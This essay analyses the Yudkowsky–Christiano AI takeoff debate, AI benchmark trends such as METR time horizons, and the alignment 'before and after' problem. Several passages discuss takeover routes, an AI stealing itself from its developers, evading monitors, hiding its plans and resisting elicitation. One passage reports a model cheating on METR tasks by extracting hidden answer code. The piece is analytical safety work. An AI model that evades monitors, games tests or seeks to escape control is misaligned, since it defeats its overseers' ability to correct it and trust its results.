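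Christiano has tried to provide an account with quantities that people can track, such as how quickly research makes a fixed task cheaper. Yudkowsky's theory has a reproduction factor for self-improvement, a natural equivalent of the neutron reproduction factor that Fermi measured. If anyone could measure the factor for self-improvement while it was still below 1, the sharp-threshold side could predict when the trend should break. But Yudkowsky does not think anyone can measure even how fast human researchers improve AI.

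## Predicting the outcome without predicting the path

Yudkowsky does not need to measure self-improvement if he claims only to know where it leads. In his September 2021 debate with Christiano, he compared AI progress to a climb through the atmosphere and said he was much more confident about what happens above the turbulence than about the turbulence itself. Someone who reasons this way can be sure of the outcome of the next ten years while being unsure about almost every event along the way.

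### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares open *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by separating easy calls about the future from hard ones. They can't predict which numbers you will pick for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but they can predict that you won't win. They can't predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into a glass of hot water, but they know the cube will melt. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their summary that "we know where almost all paths lead." It also lists other forecasts they count as easy, including one that someone could have made in 1975, that future chess programs would not throw away their queens.

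The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, as an example under *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A weaker player can't predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but she can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think that as an AI gets smarter, people generally find it harder to predict what it will do and easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

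An amateur can predict the result of a Stockfish game better than its moves, even though the moves determine the result. If she plays out the game on paper using her best guess at each of Stockfish's moves, she might get a draw, because her guesses are only as good as her own chess. She should still bet on Stockfish, because she knows from its record against other players that when it departs from her guesses, it has usually found a better move.

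Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that it would kill everyone if somebody built it with anything like today's methods. They consider the weapons it would use a hard call, and they don't give a date, so they offer the story of Sable only as an example. Quirk worried that readers who found holes in the plot would think they had refuted the book.

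### When such a forecast is sound

Predicting an outcome without predicting the path works only if many different paths lead to that outcome. Forecasters also need evidence for this that does not come from imagining the paths.

The ice cube meets both conditions. Melting 20 grams of ice at 0°C takes about 6,700 joules. A glass with 200 grams of water at 80°C releases about 67,000 joules as it cools to 0°C, ten times what is needed, so the ice melts however the molecules move. Physicists measured these quantities long before anyone dropped this cube. The same figures show that the forecast would fail with only 10 grams of hot water, which would melt just half the ice.

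Covid-19 met the conditions early in 2020, while it was mostly confined to China. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander recalls that a very contagious virus had already escaped containment, so a pandemic was obviously coming, although the media kept calling this speculative. Nobody could have predicted which traveller would bring the virus to a given city, but any of thousands could have, and doctors had already seen how easily it spread.

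In the 1960s and 1970s, overpopulation looked like an equally easy call to many people. They expected population to outgrow the food supply whatever anyone did. Alexander points out that governments forcibly sterilised millions of people as a result. The forecasters assumed that crop yields and parents' choices about family size would change too slowly to matter, but both changed a great deal. The people who made each forecast felt certain, so we can't use that feeling to identify the easy calls.

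Predicting the outcome also requires evidence about the starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero, which has an estimated rating of about 3,500, against about 2,500 for a grandmaster. By the standard formula, AlphaZero should score about 997 points in 1,000 games. But each pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so without its queen AlphaZero would play at about 1,500, and the grandmaster should score about 997 points instead.

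This is only a rough estimate, because it treats a missing queen as a loss of rating points, and an engine trained to play without one might do much better. A commenter in the thread *Can you offer more explanation for* objected more broadly that a narrow program in a game with fixed rules could show only the least a superintelligence might do, since a superintelligence would not be confined to the board. He may be right, but then chess can't show how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome.

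Even a sound prediction can occasionally fail. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up about ten kilometres above the ground in 1972. Anyone would have predicted her death, but she survived.

### Whether the case for catastrophe qualifies

Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. The forecast holds only if nearly all paths lead to the same answer to each question.

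Yudkowsky and Soares make their strongest case on takeover. Quirk writes that they describe many ways a superintelligence could win, only one of which has to work, and he agrees that it could defeat humanity. They also have some independent evidence, since groups with much better technology have usually beaten groups without it, and they compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns.

But extra routes help much less if they share a weak point. Suppose an AI has ten routes to taking over, each with a 20% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 89%. If they all first require the AI to steal a copy of itself from its developers, which has a 50% chance of working, the figure falls to about 45%. Sable has to steal itself, get into biology laboratories and hide its plans. Kraus suggests that better security could stop it at the first two steps,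 and that cheap language models could read its memories and emails for signs of a plot. He adds that billions of capable AI agents might already exist and help to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, so they might collude and leave people out.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until nobody can predict the detailed behaviour. According to *The Power of Intelligence*, intelligence brings diminishing returns in such a system because planning depends on prediction. However, in simple chaotic systems people can often predict the statistics but not the individual events. Even a superintelligence therefore couldn't rely on a plan that needed a hundred people to react in exactly the right order. It would need a plan that worked however they reacted, and nobody knows how many such plans there are.

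Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, trained to keep people chatting, to show that many different goals would lead to the same end. Alexander retells four versions of the story, and people lose in all of them. If training goes exactly to plan, a superintelligent Mink locks people in cages and makes them chat happily around the clock. With one minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everybody. In the third version, strange strings of text set off its engagement detector better than any conversation does, and in the fourth it comes to like angry partners.

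These stories support the claim that people lose if a superintelligence has the wrong goal, but they don't show how often training would produce a wrong goal. We know that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose because we can count the possible tickets and the draw is random. Nobody can count an AI's possible goals, and training does not pick them at random. People routinely write English sentences, even though almost no random string of letters is one. Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence that training usually misses its target, and they rely heavily on human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Kraus points out that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. He also doubts that nuclear weapons are a good comparison, because they developed out of lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly out of fairly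 harmless chat assistants.

Yudkowsky answers that all such tests would come before the first critical try. If he is right that they reveal little about that try, pauses and tests help much less than Kraus supposes.

In 2021, Yudkowsky took the same attitude to what happens before superintelligence. He imagined a company selling superhuman translation for six months and making a lot of money, and a dangerous AI emerging from a crowded industry through many small improvements, much as Christiano expects. In both cases he thought everyone would still die. He also considered operators who notice that an early AI is avoiding detection, back off and try to align it. He expected them to fail, and expected somebody else to continue if they then refused to.

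On all of these routes, nobody learns to align AI in time. Christiano cares about the route mainly because a longer one might change that, so Yudkowsky can't answer him by listing more routes on which people fail. Kraus adds that people might see job losses, scams and attacks along the way and demand regulation rather than sleepwalk into superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people respond well to shocks, but they think governments could stop AI development by treaty. Their forecast is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, so a treaty that prevented it would not refute them. Quirk recalls that people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the danger but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die."

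Multiplying the answers to the three questions gives a rough estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that alignment fails, 90% that the AI then wins, and 90% that nothing beforehand prevents it. The chance of catastrophe is then about 73%. Reaching 95% would require an average of about 98.3% on each question. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, which would require an average of more than 99.8%. A sceptic who gave even odds on all three would still get 12.5%.

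Alexander considers a similar argument, in which critics multiply several uncertain delays until the danger seems a century away. He thinks it is hard to do this honestly and get below a 5 to 10% chance of disaster within a decade. His own estimate of the risk is below 25%, which is still far from an easy call in either direction. For readers who can't judge the argument, Yudkowsky and Soares make the more modest claim that it isn't an easy call that everything will be fine. They support this claim much better than they support near-certain extinction. Quirk thinks the modest claim is enough for policy, because he would not build a superintelligence whether the chance of disaster was 10%, 50% or 90%.

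### What a smooth year is worth

Yudkowsky, who expects business as usual until a sharp end, described Christiano's story as one in which "things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world smoothly." If both men expect current trends to continue in the near term, the next few years can't provide much evidence for one view over the other.

Here, a year counts as smooth if AI improves roughly on trend and nothing disastrous happens. If both forecasters give each year a 90% chance of being smooth, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even fifty smooth years would not change anyone's opinion about which forecaster is right.

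Now suppose the gradualist gives each year a 95% chance of being smooth and the sharp-threshold forecaster gives it 85%. One smooth year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. If those figures stay the same from year to year, five smooth years have a ratio of (0.95/0.85)^5, or about 1.74, which is about 0.8 bits of evidence. An observer who began at even odds would now put about 64% on the gradualist's view.

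After five smooth years, an observer who began 90% sure of the sharp-threshold view would still be about 84% sure of it. The sharp-threshold forecaster gave a break in the trend a 15% chance each year and the gradualist gave it only 5%, so one break would cancel the evidence from about ten smooth years. After five smooth years and one break, an observer who began at even odds would be about 37% sure of the gradualist view.

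### A forecast without a date

If the sharp-threshold forecaster thinks the years before the threshold will look ordinary, the 85% in this example depends mostly on when she expects the threshold. The table is based on the assumptions that she thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any year of a given period, and that a gradualist gave a 95% probability to five years without it.

| Threshold expected within | Her chance of five years without it | Ratio in the gradualist's favour | Even odds become |
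|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 20 years | 75% | 1.27 | 56% |
| 50 years | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

If she gives no period, nobody can calculate the ratio. Yudkowsky and Soares may have good reasons for not giving one, since predicting when a technology will arrive is much harder than predicting that it will. But the vaguer they are about timing, the less a quiet year counts against their forecast, and the less anyone can learn from it.

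Yudkowsky thought that, except in very clear cases, people could rule things out only about two years ahead. In the comments, he asked Christiano how far ahead his "Nope Vision" extended. He complained that sceptics who say something won't happen in the next five, ten or twenty years are usually right for a while, because it can happen in only one year. But he said they would say the same thing until about two years before it happened.

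Christiano did not accept a fixed limit. He said it depended on how long and robust the trend was, and he expected forecasting to get easier as a field matured and people had made the easy improvements. So they disagree about how reassuring a smooth trend is. If Yudkowsky is right, experts who see no sign of danger have ruled it out only for the next couple of years, whereas on Christiano's view a long trend in a crowded industry, which AI is becoming, can rule it out for much longer.

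### Who may claim credit afterwards

While reading "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person its arguments convince had also been "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano objected that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo had not surprised him much either. He often saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a paper with a surprisingly large result, but he saw more evidence against it. He wanted forecasts made in advance because he knew that hindsight might be distorting his judgment.

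Christiano proposed that anyone who wants to say later that events proved him right and surprised his opponents has to say something beforehand about what he expects. He was willing to accept that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky might make no difference to anything they could observe before the end. But in that case, he said, Yudkowsky should not claim credit for his worldview's predictions or blame the rival worldview for bad ones. The same rule applies to gradualists, who can't count a smooth decade as a victory if Yudkowsky also expected one.

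Yudkowsky answered that Christiano did not need a disagreement to start making forecasts. If Christiano wrote down his view of the next five years and it came true, he would collect "Bayes points" even if nobody had contradicted him. On this basis, Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, with clearly predicting both models. He also told Christiano that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the stock market, whether or not Yudkowsky had bet against him.

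Both men have a point, but they are talking about different kinds of credit. If Christiano published his expectations and they turned out to be right, he would show that he was a good forecaster and give people a reason to trust him about AI in general. That would not show which of the two stories was true unless people also knew how likely Yudkowsky had thought the same events were.

Christiano made this objection with an example. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance, and Christiano gives each 5%. If none of them happens, Christiano gains a little over one bit of evidence in his favor. But if only Christiano publishes his estimate, and two out of twenty such events happen, he does not know what to conclude about Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky had also published his 20%, Christiano could conclude very little, because that result is only about 1.4 times as likely on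 Christiano's figures as on Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky eventually gave some probabilities, and Christiano worked out how much they could learn from questions on which he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12%. If there were eight such questions and none of the events happened, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky would double. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky's relative weight would rise by a factor of about 1.5.

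## What smooth benchmark trends show

Christiano and Yudkowsky both tend to predict the near future by extending straight trend lines. In 2021 they had few trends to extend, and Christiano had to reason from Go ratings and guesses about translation quality. Evaluators have since measured the abilities of most leading AI models. Scores on the broadest measures have risen smoothly, though scores on some individual tests have jumped within months.

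### The trends so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series. It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, records how long they take, and has AI models try the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. The AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person.

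METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228. These are some of its estimates.

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

From 2019, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. Counting only models from 2024 onwards, it doubled every 89 days, which is about 17-fold growth a year.

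The models then became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. On 20 November, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is slower than doubling every 89 days, but the tasks have changed, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

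Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* repeats a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 17-point gain equals 3.4 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.8 months. This is close to METR's newest figure, though people found the rule by comparing the two measures.

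The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. By ARC Prize's figures, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Those scores come from the Standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to the test). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize's president called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change".

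None of these models is the newest. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2 and that Google's Gemini Neon has had very positive reviews.

### How precise the time horizons are

In January 2026, a main developer of the time-horizon method wrote for METR that many people overstate its precision. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had made all the curves too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

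Other reasonable choices change the estimate as much. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes using all its tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes using only the tasks it had kept private. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Without occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve can be much steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

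These problems are worst at the top of the scale, where METR has few tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated the completion times for the rest.

In June, METR also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes gave a much longer time horizon than counting them as failures. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

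The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubled every horizon would leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that would affect the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take.

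Gradualists can rely on the slope of a trend more than on any single data point. But Yudkowsky expected smooth technological trends too, and a steady slope counts against his view only if it also describes the abilities he expects to jump.

### Why the average is smoother than its parts

METR's headline time horizon a little more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but success rates on some individual tasks changed far more. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a task that involved training a small chat model, and from 0% to 83% on a task about finding a formula to fit data. On another public task, both models failed every attempt.

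Averaging hides changes like these. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and for each task, models go from never solving it to always solving it within a single month. If those months are spread evenly over four years, the average score rises by about two points a month, and nobody could tell from the average that any ability had arrived suddenly. If one of the tasks were dangerous, mastering it would add one point to the average.

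The choice of scale also decides what counts as a big change. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose 62 percentage points from March to September, from 0.5% to 62.7%, and switching harness raised Astra's score another 37 points on the same day, to 99.9%. Measured in odds, the second gain is larger. Six months of progress multiplied the odds by about 330, from 1:199 to about 1.7:1, while the harness switch multiplied them by nearly 600. Odds are not an especially natural way to read ARC-AGI-3, because it also rewards efficiency. Anyone who combines tests into an index has to choose a scale, and that choice can make the same history look steady or jumpy.

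Tests also have floors and ceilings, so a score moves only while a model's ability lies within the range of difficulty the test covers. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Any system with an ability between those two levels would have got the same score. Epoch AI thought the medal mainly showed reliability, because each system had only one chance to submit its proofs.

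To keep a trend going, evaluators have to replace tests that have become too easy, as METR did in November, but each replacement slightly changes what they measure. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and rose for recent ones (by 55% for GPT-5).

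### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about whether the jumps in single tests are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. These jumps seemed to support the sharp-threshold view, because developers were only making the models bigger.

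Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rules caused most of the jumps. Suppose a model has to get five digits right and receives no credit otherwise. It scores 3% if it gets each digit right half the time, 33% at 80% per digit, and 77% at 95%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, they found that the smaller models also did better than chance. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

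Later work supported part of each position. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved, even under smooth scoring rules. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in smaller models. In some cases, this made it possible to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

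Gradualists can conclude from this that people can often predict a jump by looking for partial success or training a weaker model on the task. The sharp-threshold side can reply that all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. An AI that gets 95% of the way through an escape from its developers' computers has not escaped, and its operators may or may not notice the attempt.

According to thezvi, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models (another way of expressing loss) has improved over time, and has recently suggested that companies use perplexity to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity is a good candidate for a smooth measure, but if some abilities appear only once loss falls far enough, a steady fall in perplexity would not mean that abilities arrive steadily.

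### A hundred steps in a row

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that AI agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the individual steps. In a simple model of this, a task has 100 steps, the agent must get every one right, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of finishing is then its reliability per step raised to the 100th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Number of steps at which success is 50% |
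|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Someone who tests only the 100-step task sees an agent that is useless, then one that works about a third of the time, then one that nearly always works. The last column grows about tenfold each time errors fall tenfold. If errors fell at a constant rate, a METR-style chart with a logarithmic axis would show a straight line. So one would expect a steady trend in time horizon even while abilities that need long sequences of steps arrive abruptly.

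A gradualist can point to the column for ten steps, where an agent with 90% reliability already finishes a third of the tasks. People who watch tasks of several lengths therefore get plenty of warning. A defender of the sharp-threshold view can answer that the warning is useful only if people know how many steps the dangerous task has. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to defeat human control, or whether an AI could find a shorter route.

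Unlike this model, real agents can notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and learns to catch nine in ten of its errors has an effective reliability of 99%, which raises its chance of finishing the 100-step task from 0.003% to 37%. One modest new skill could therefore cause a large jump. Real agents' failures are also not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks it always fails, it presumably lacks something that being more careful would not provide.

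We can learn very little about high reliability from the time-horizon data. In METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. By the same formula, its 99% horizon would be less than half a minute, but that number is unreliable because the curve fits very easy tasks badly. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, though it expects them to follow a similar trend. The AI in the earlier example waits until it is more than 99% sure of escaping notice, and there are hardly any data at that level of reliability.

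### What the vertical axis measures

Gradualists mainly take from the curves that each new system has scored close to the existing trend. If that continues, they expect the next system to resemble the last, so people who have studied the last one will already know much of what they need. Their evidence is good for broad averages but weaker for single abilities.

In the 2021 debate, Christiano also predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this prediction. Scores were close to zero in March, but in September Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Christiano could reply, as he did about Atari games, that the benchmark was new and developers had only begun to work on it. That reply would be weaker here, because the companies involved are spending enormous sums on making their models learn new things.

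Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say what belongs on the vertical axis. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) develops a similar objection without taking Yudkowsky's side on takeoff. On a Celsius thermometer, each degree is the same increase in temperature. Lewis calls this an interval scale and argues that nobody has one for AI capability. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. Lewis thinks that without an interval scale, nobody can establish that AI is improving exponentially or that a particular model was a big leap.

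METR's axis avoids part of this problem, because an hour of human work is a real quantity. But doubling from one hour to two may require a very different improvement from doubling from 20 hours to 40. The hours also come from clean tasks that a computer can mark. Naam compared them with figures from inside the companies and found that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from ECI scores gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

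Progress on real work has still been quick but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents went from succeeding at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026 to 46% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Judgment lags further behind. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes the gap to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. The zero on evaluation design can reasonably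 be read in two ways. A gradualist would expect judgment to improve bit by bit as developers work on it. Someone who believes in a core of generality might say that judgment is the missing piece, and that a score of zero does not show how far away it is.

People who expect a sharp threshold mainly reply that no benchmark measures the point at which people lose control. A gauge can show a reservoir rising steadily for weeks, but predicting a flood also requires knowing the height of the dam. METR's curve is like the gauge. It tracks rising capability, but the point at which people lose control depends on how well developers secure their systems, what the AI is trying to do, and how easily it could hide its plans, and the curve measures none of these.

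### The acceleration since 2024

Two measurements suggest that progress has sped up. In METR's January data, the doubling time since 2024 was less than half the figure for the whole period since 2019. More recently, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement).

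Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam thinks Anthropic's public gains came largely from catching up with its rivals. He cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a company moving twice as fast, unless much of their work doesn't limit progress or they overestimated.

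The shape of the curve also depends on which data points are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. Adding the unreleased models makes the line look permanently steeper. A single step could come from one new technique, whereas one would expect a lasting change of slope if AI is helping to build its successors.

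If METR is right, the acceleration fits the path Christiano expected better than the one Yudkowsky expected. Christiano thought mediocre AI would speed up research for a good while before anything stronger arrived, whereas Yudkowsky thought that stage would last about a month. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster about a year ago, and people still direct the research. Yudkowsky could answer that today's systems multiply human effort but don't sustain progress by themselves, so the stage he was describing hasn't begun. That fits his chain-reaction model, but he would then need to say what a mediocre self-improver looks like.

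The earlier acceleration, from 2024, is harder to count in favor of either man's view. It coincided with new methods, reinforcement learning and longer computation when answering, which made the trend steeper without a visible jump in the level. Yudkowsky expected new techniques to matter more than extra layers. Christiano expected changes to accumulate without a sudden leap in what the best models can do, and METR's chart shows that pattern.

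Christiano does not find the acceleration reassuring. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted progress would become very rapid very soon, with AI possibly taking over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His 2021 model already implied that if the pace of research has just doubled, and later doublings take six months and then three, there will be many intermediate systems but very little time to study each.

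### Measurements that could separate the views

More benchmark data would not do much to settle the disagreement, since both sides expect the curves to keep rising. A better test would measure how far AI research can run without people. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile suggests a method, because Fermi's team could tell from neutron counts how close their pile was to sustaining a reaction. If the reproduction factor k is below 1, one starting neutron leads on average to k more, then k², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k).

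Evaluators could run a similar test on AI. They could give a team of agents a fixed amount of computing power and one useful improvement, withdraw human help, and measure how much further progress the agents make before they stall. If the total, including the original improvement, is twice the original, k is 0.5. A total of five times gives 0.8, and ten times gives 0.9. Christiano's view predicts that successive models will produce totals such as 2, 3, 5 and 10 over several years, and that k will then stay only slightly above 1 for a while. Yudkowsky's view predicts that the total will stay close to 1 until a model comes along that does not stall.

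The experiment would need a unit of improvement, which again raises the question of what to plot on the vertical axis. The measure Christiano suggested in 2021, the amount of computation needed to do a fixed task, would probably be good enough, because the experiment compares gains on the same measure. The experiment would also become dangerous as k approached 1, so evaluators would have to stop early and extrapolate.

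A second approach is to measure control directly. Evaluators could put each new model in a sealed test, instruct it to carry out a forbidden action without alerting a monitor, and record how often it succeeds. If the success rate climbed through 5%, 20% and 50% over several generations, people would have time to improve their monitors. If it jumped from near zero to near 100% in a single generation, Yudkowsky's expectation of a sharp threshold would look much more plausible.

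This depends on models trying their hardest. Evaluators can train a copy of the model on the task to bring out abilities it doesn't show, much as Snell and colleagues did with small models, and that would catch some models that hold back. But a sufficiently capable model might resist the extra training or recognise the test. Its success rate would then stay low, like that of a model that could not evade the monitor.

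## Whether alignment lessons carry over to more capable systems

Developers can learn about a model by testing it in a sealed environment, but they also need to know about its successors, up to the first one able to defeat human control. Yudkowsky and Soares think experience with weaker systems will not prepare anyone for that system, and much of their case for a sharp threshold depends on this claim.

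### The gap between before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues quote the passage, which describes a gap between two periods. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. The argument has three steps:

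1. Developers can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over.
2. The methods must then work on a system that could take over, the first time anyone runs one.
3. The two kinds of system differ in ways that make the methods fail.

Few people in this debate dispute the first two steps. If a misaligned system could take over, testing it would already be the critical try. They disagree about whether the differences between that system and earlier ones would make the methods fail. Every new system differs from the last, and engineers often apply what they learned from small versions to large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore holds only if some differences break the methods and nobody can discover those differences in time.

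Bensinger, in his exchange with MacAskill, imagined a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. If a coup takes 5,000 soldiers, a loyal general and a disloyal one who knows this will both behave well for the first 4,999 days. A good record of any length up to then is therefore no evidence of loyalty. If the ruler could read minds, he might catch the general wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, and he might find a way to stop the thought. He would still have to hope that the fix lasted once the general had enough soldiers to succeed.

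This comparison is only worrying if the general might be disloyal. Someone who expects training to produce loyal AIs can accept everything Bensinger says about the soldiers. So researchers need to find out how often training produces an AI with hidden aims, and whether the methods that find and remove such aims in weak AIs also work on strong ones.

### Why ability might carry over when good behaviour does not

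In the last of the 2021 dialogues, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that people train by rating its replies to emails and tweets. Yudkowsky called such situations "weak-safe" because the AI is not clever enough to do damage and can't fool people, so they can rate its answers well. But he thought an AI able to protect the world from other AIs would have to do very different work, such as designing molecular machines. He argued that developers couldn't extend the training to that work by rating a billion designs, because the first lethal design would kill everyone who could rate the rest.

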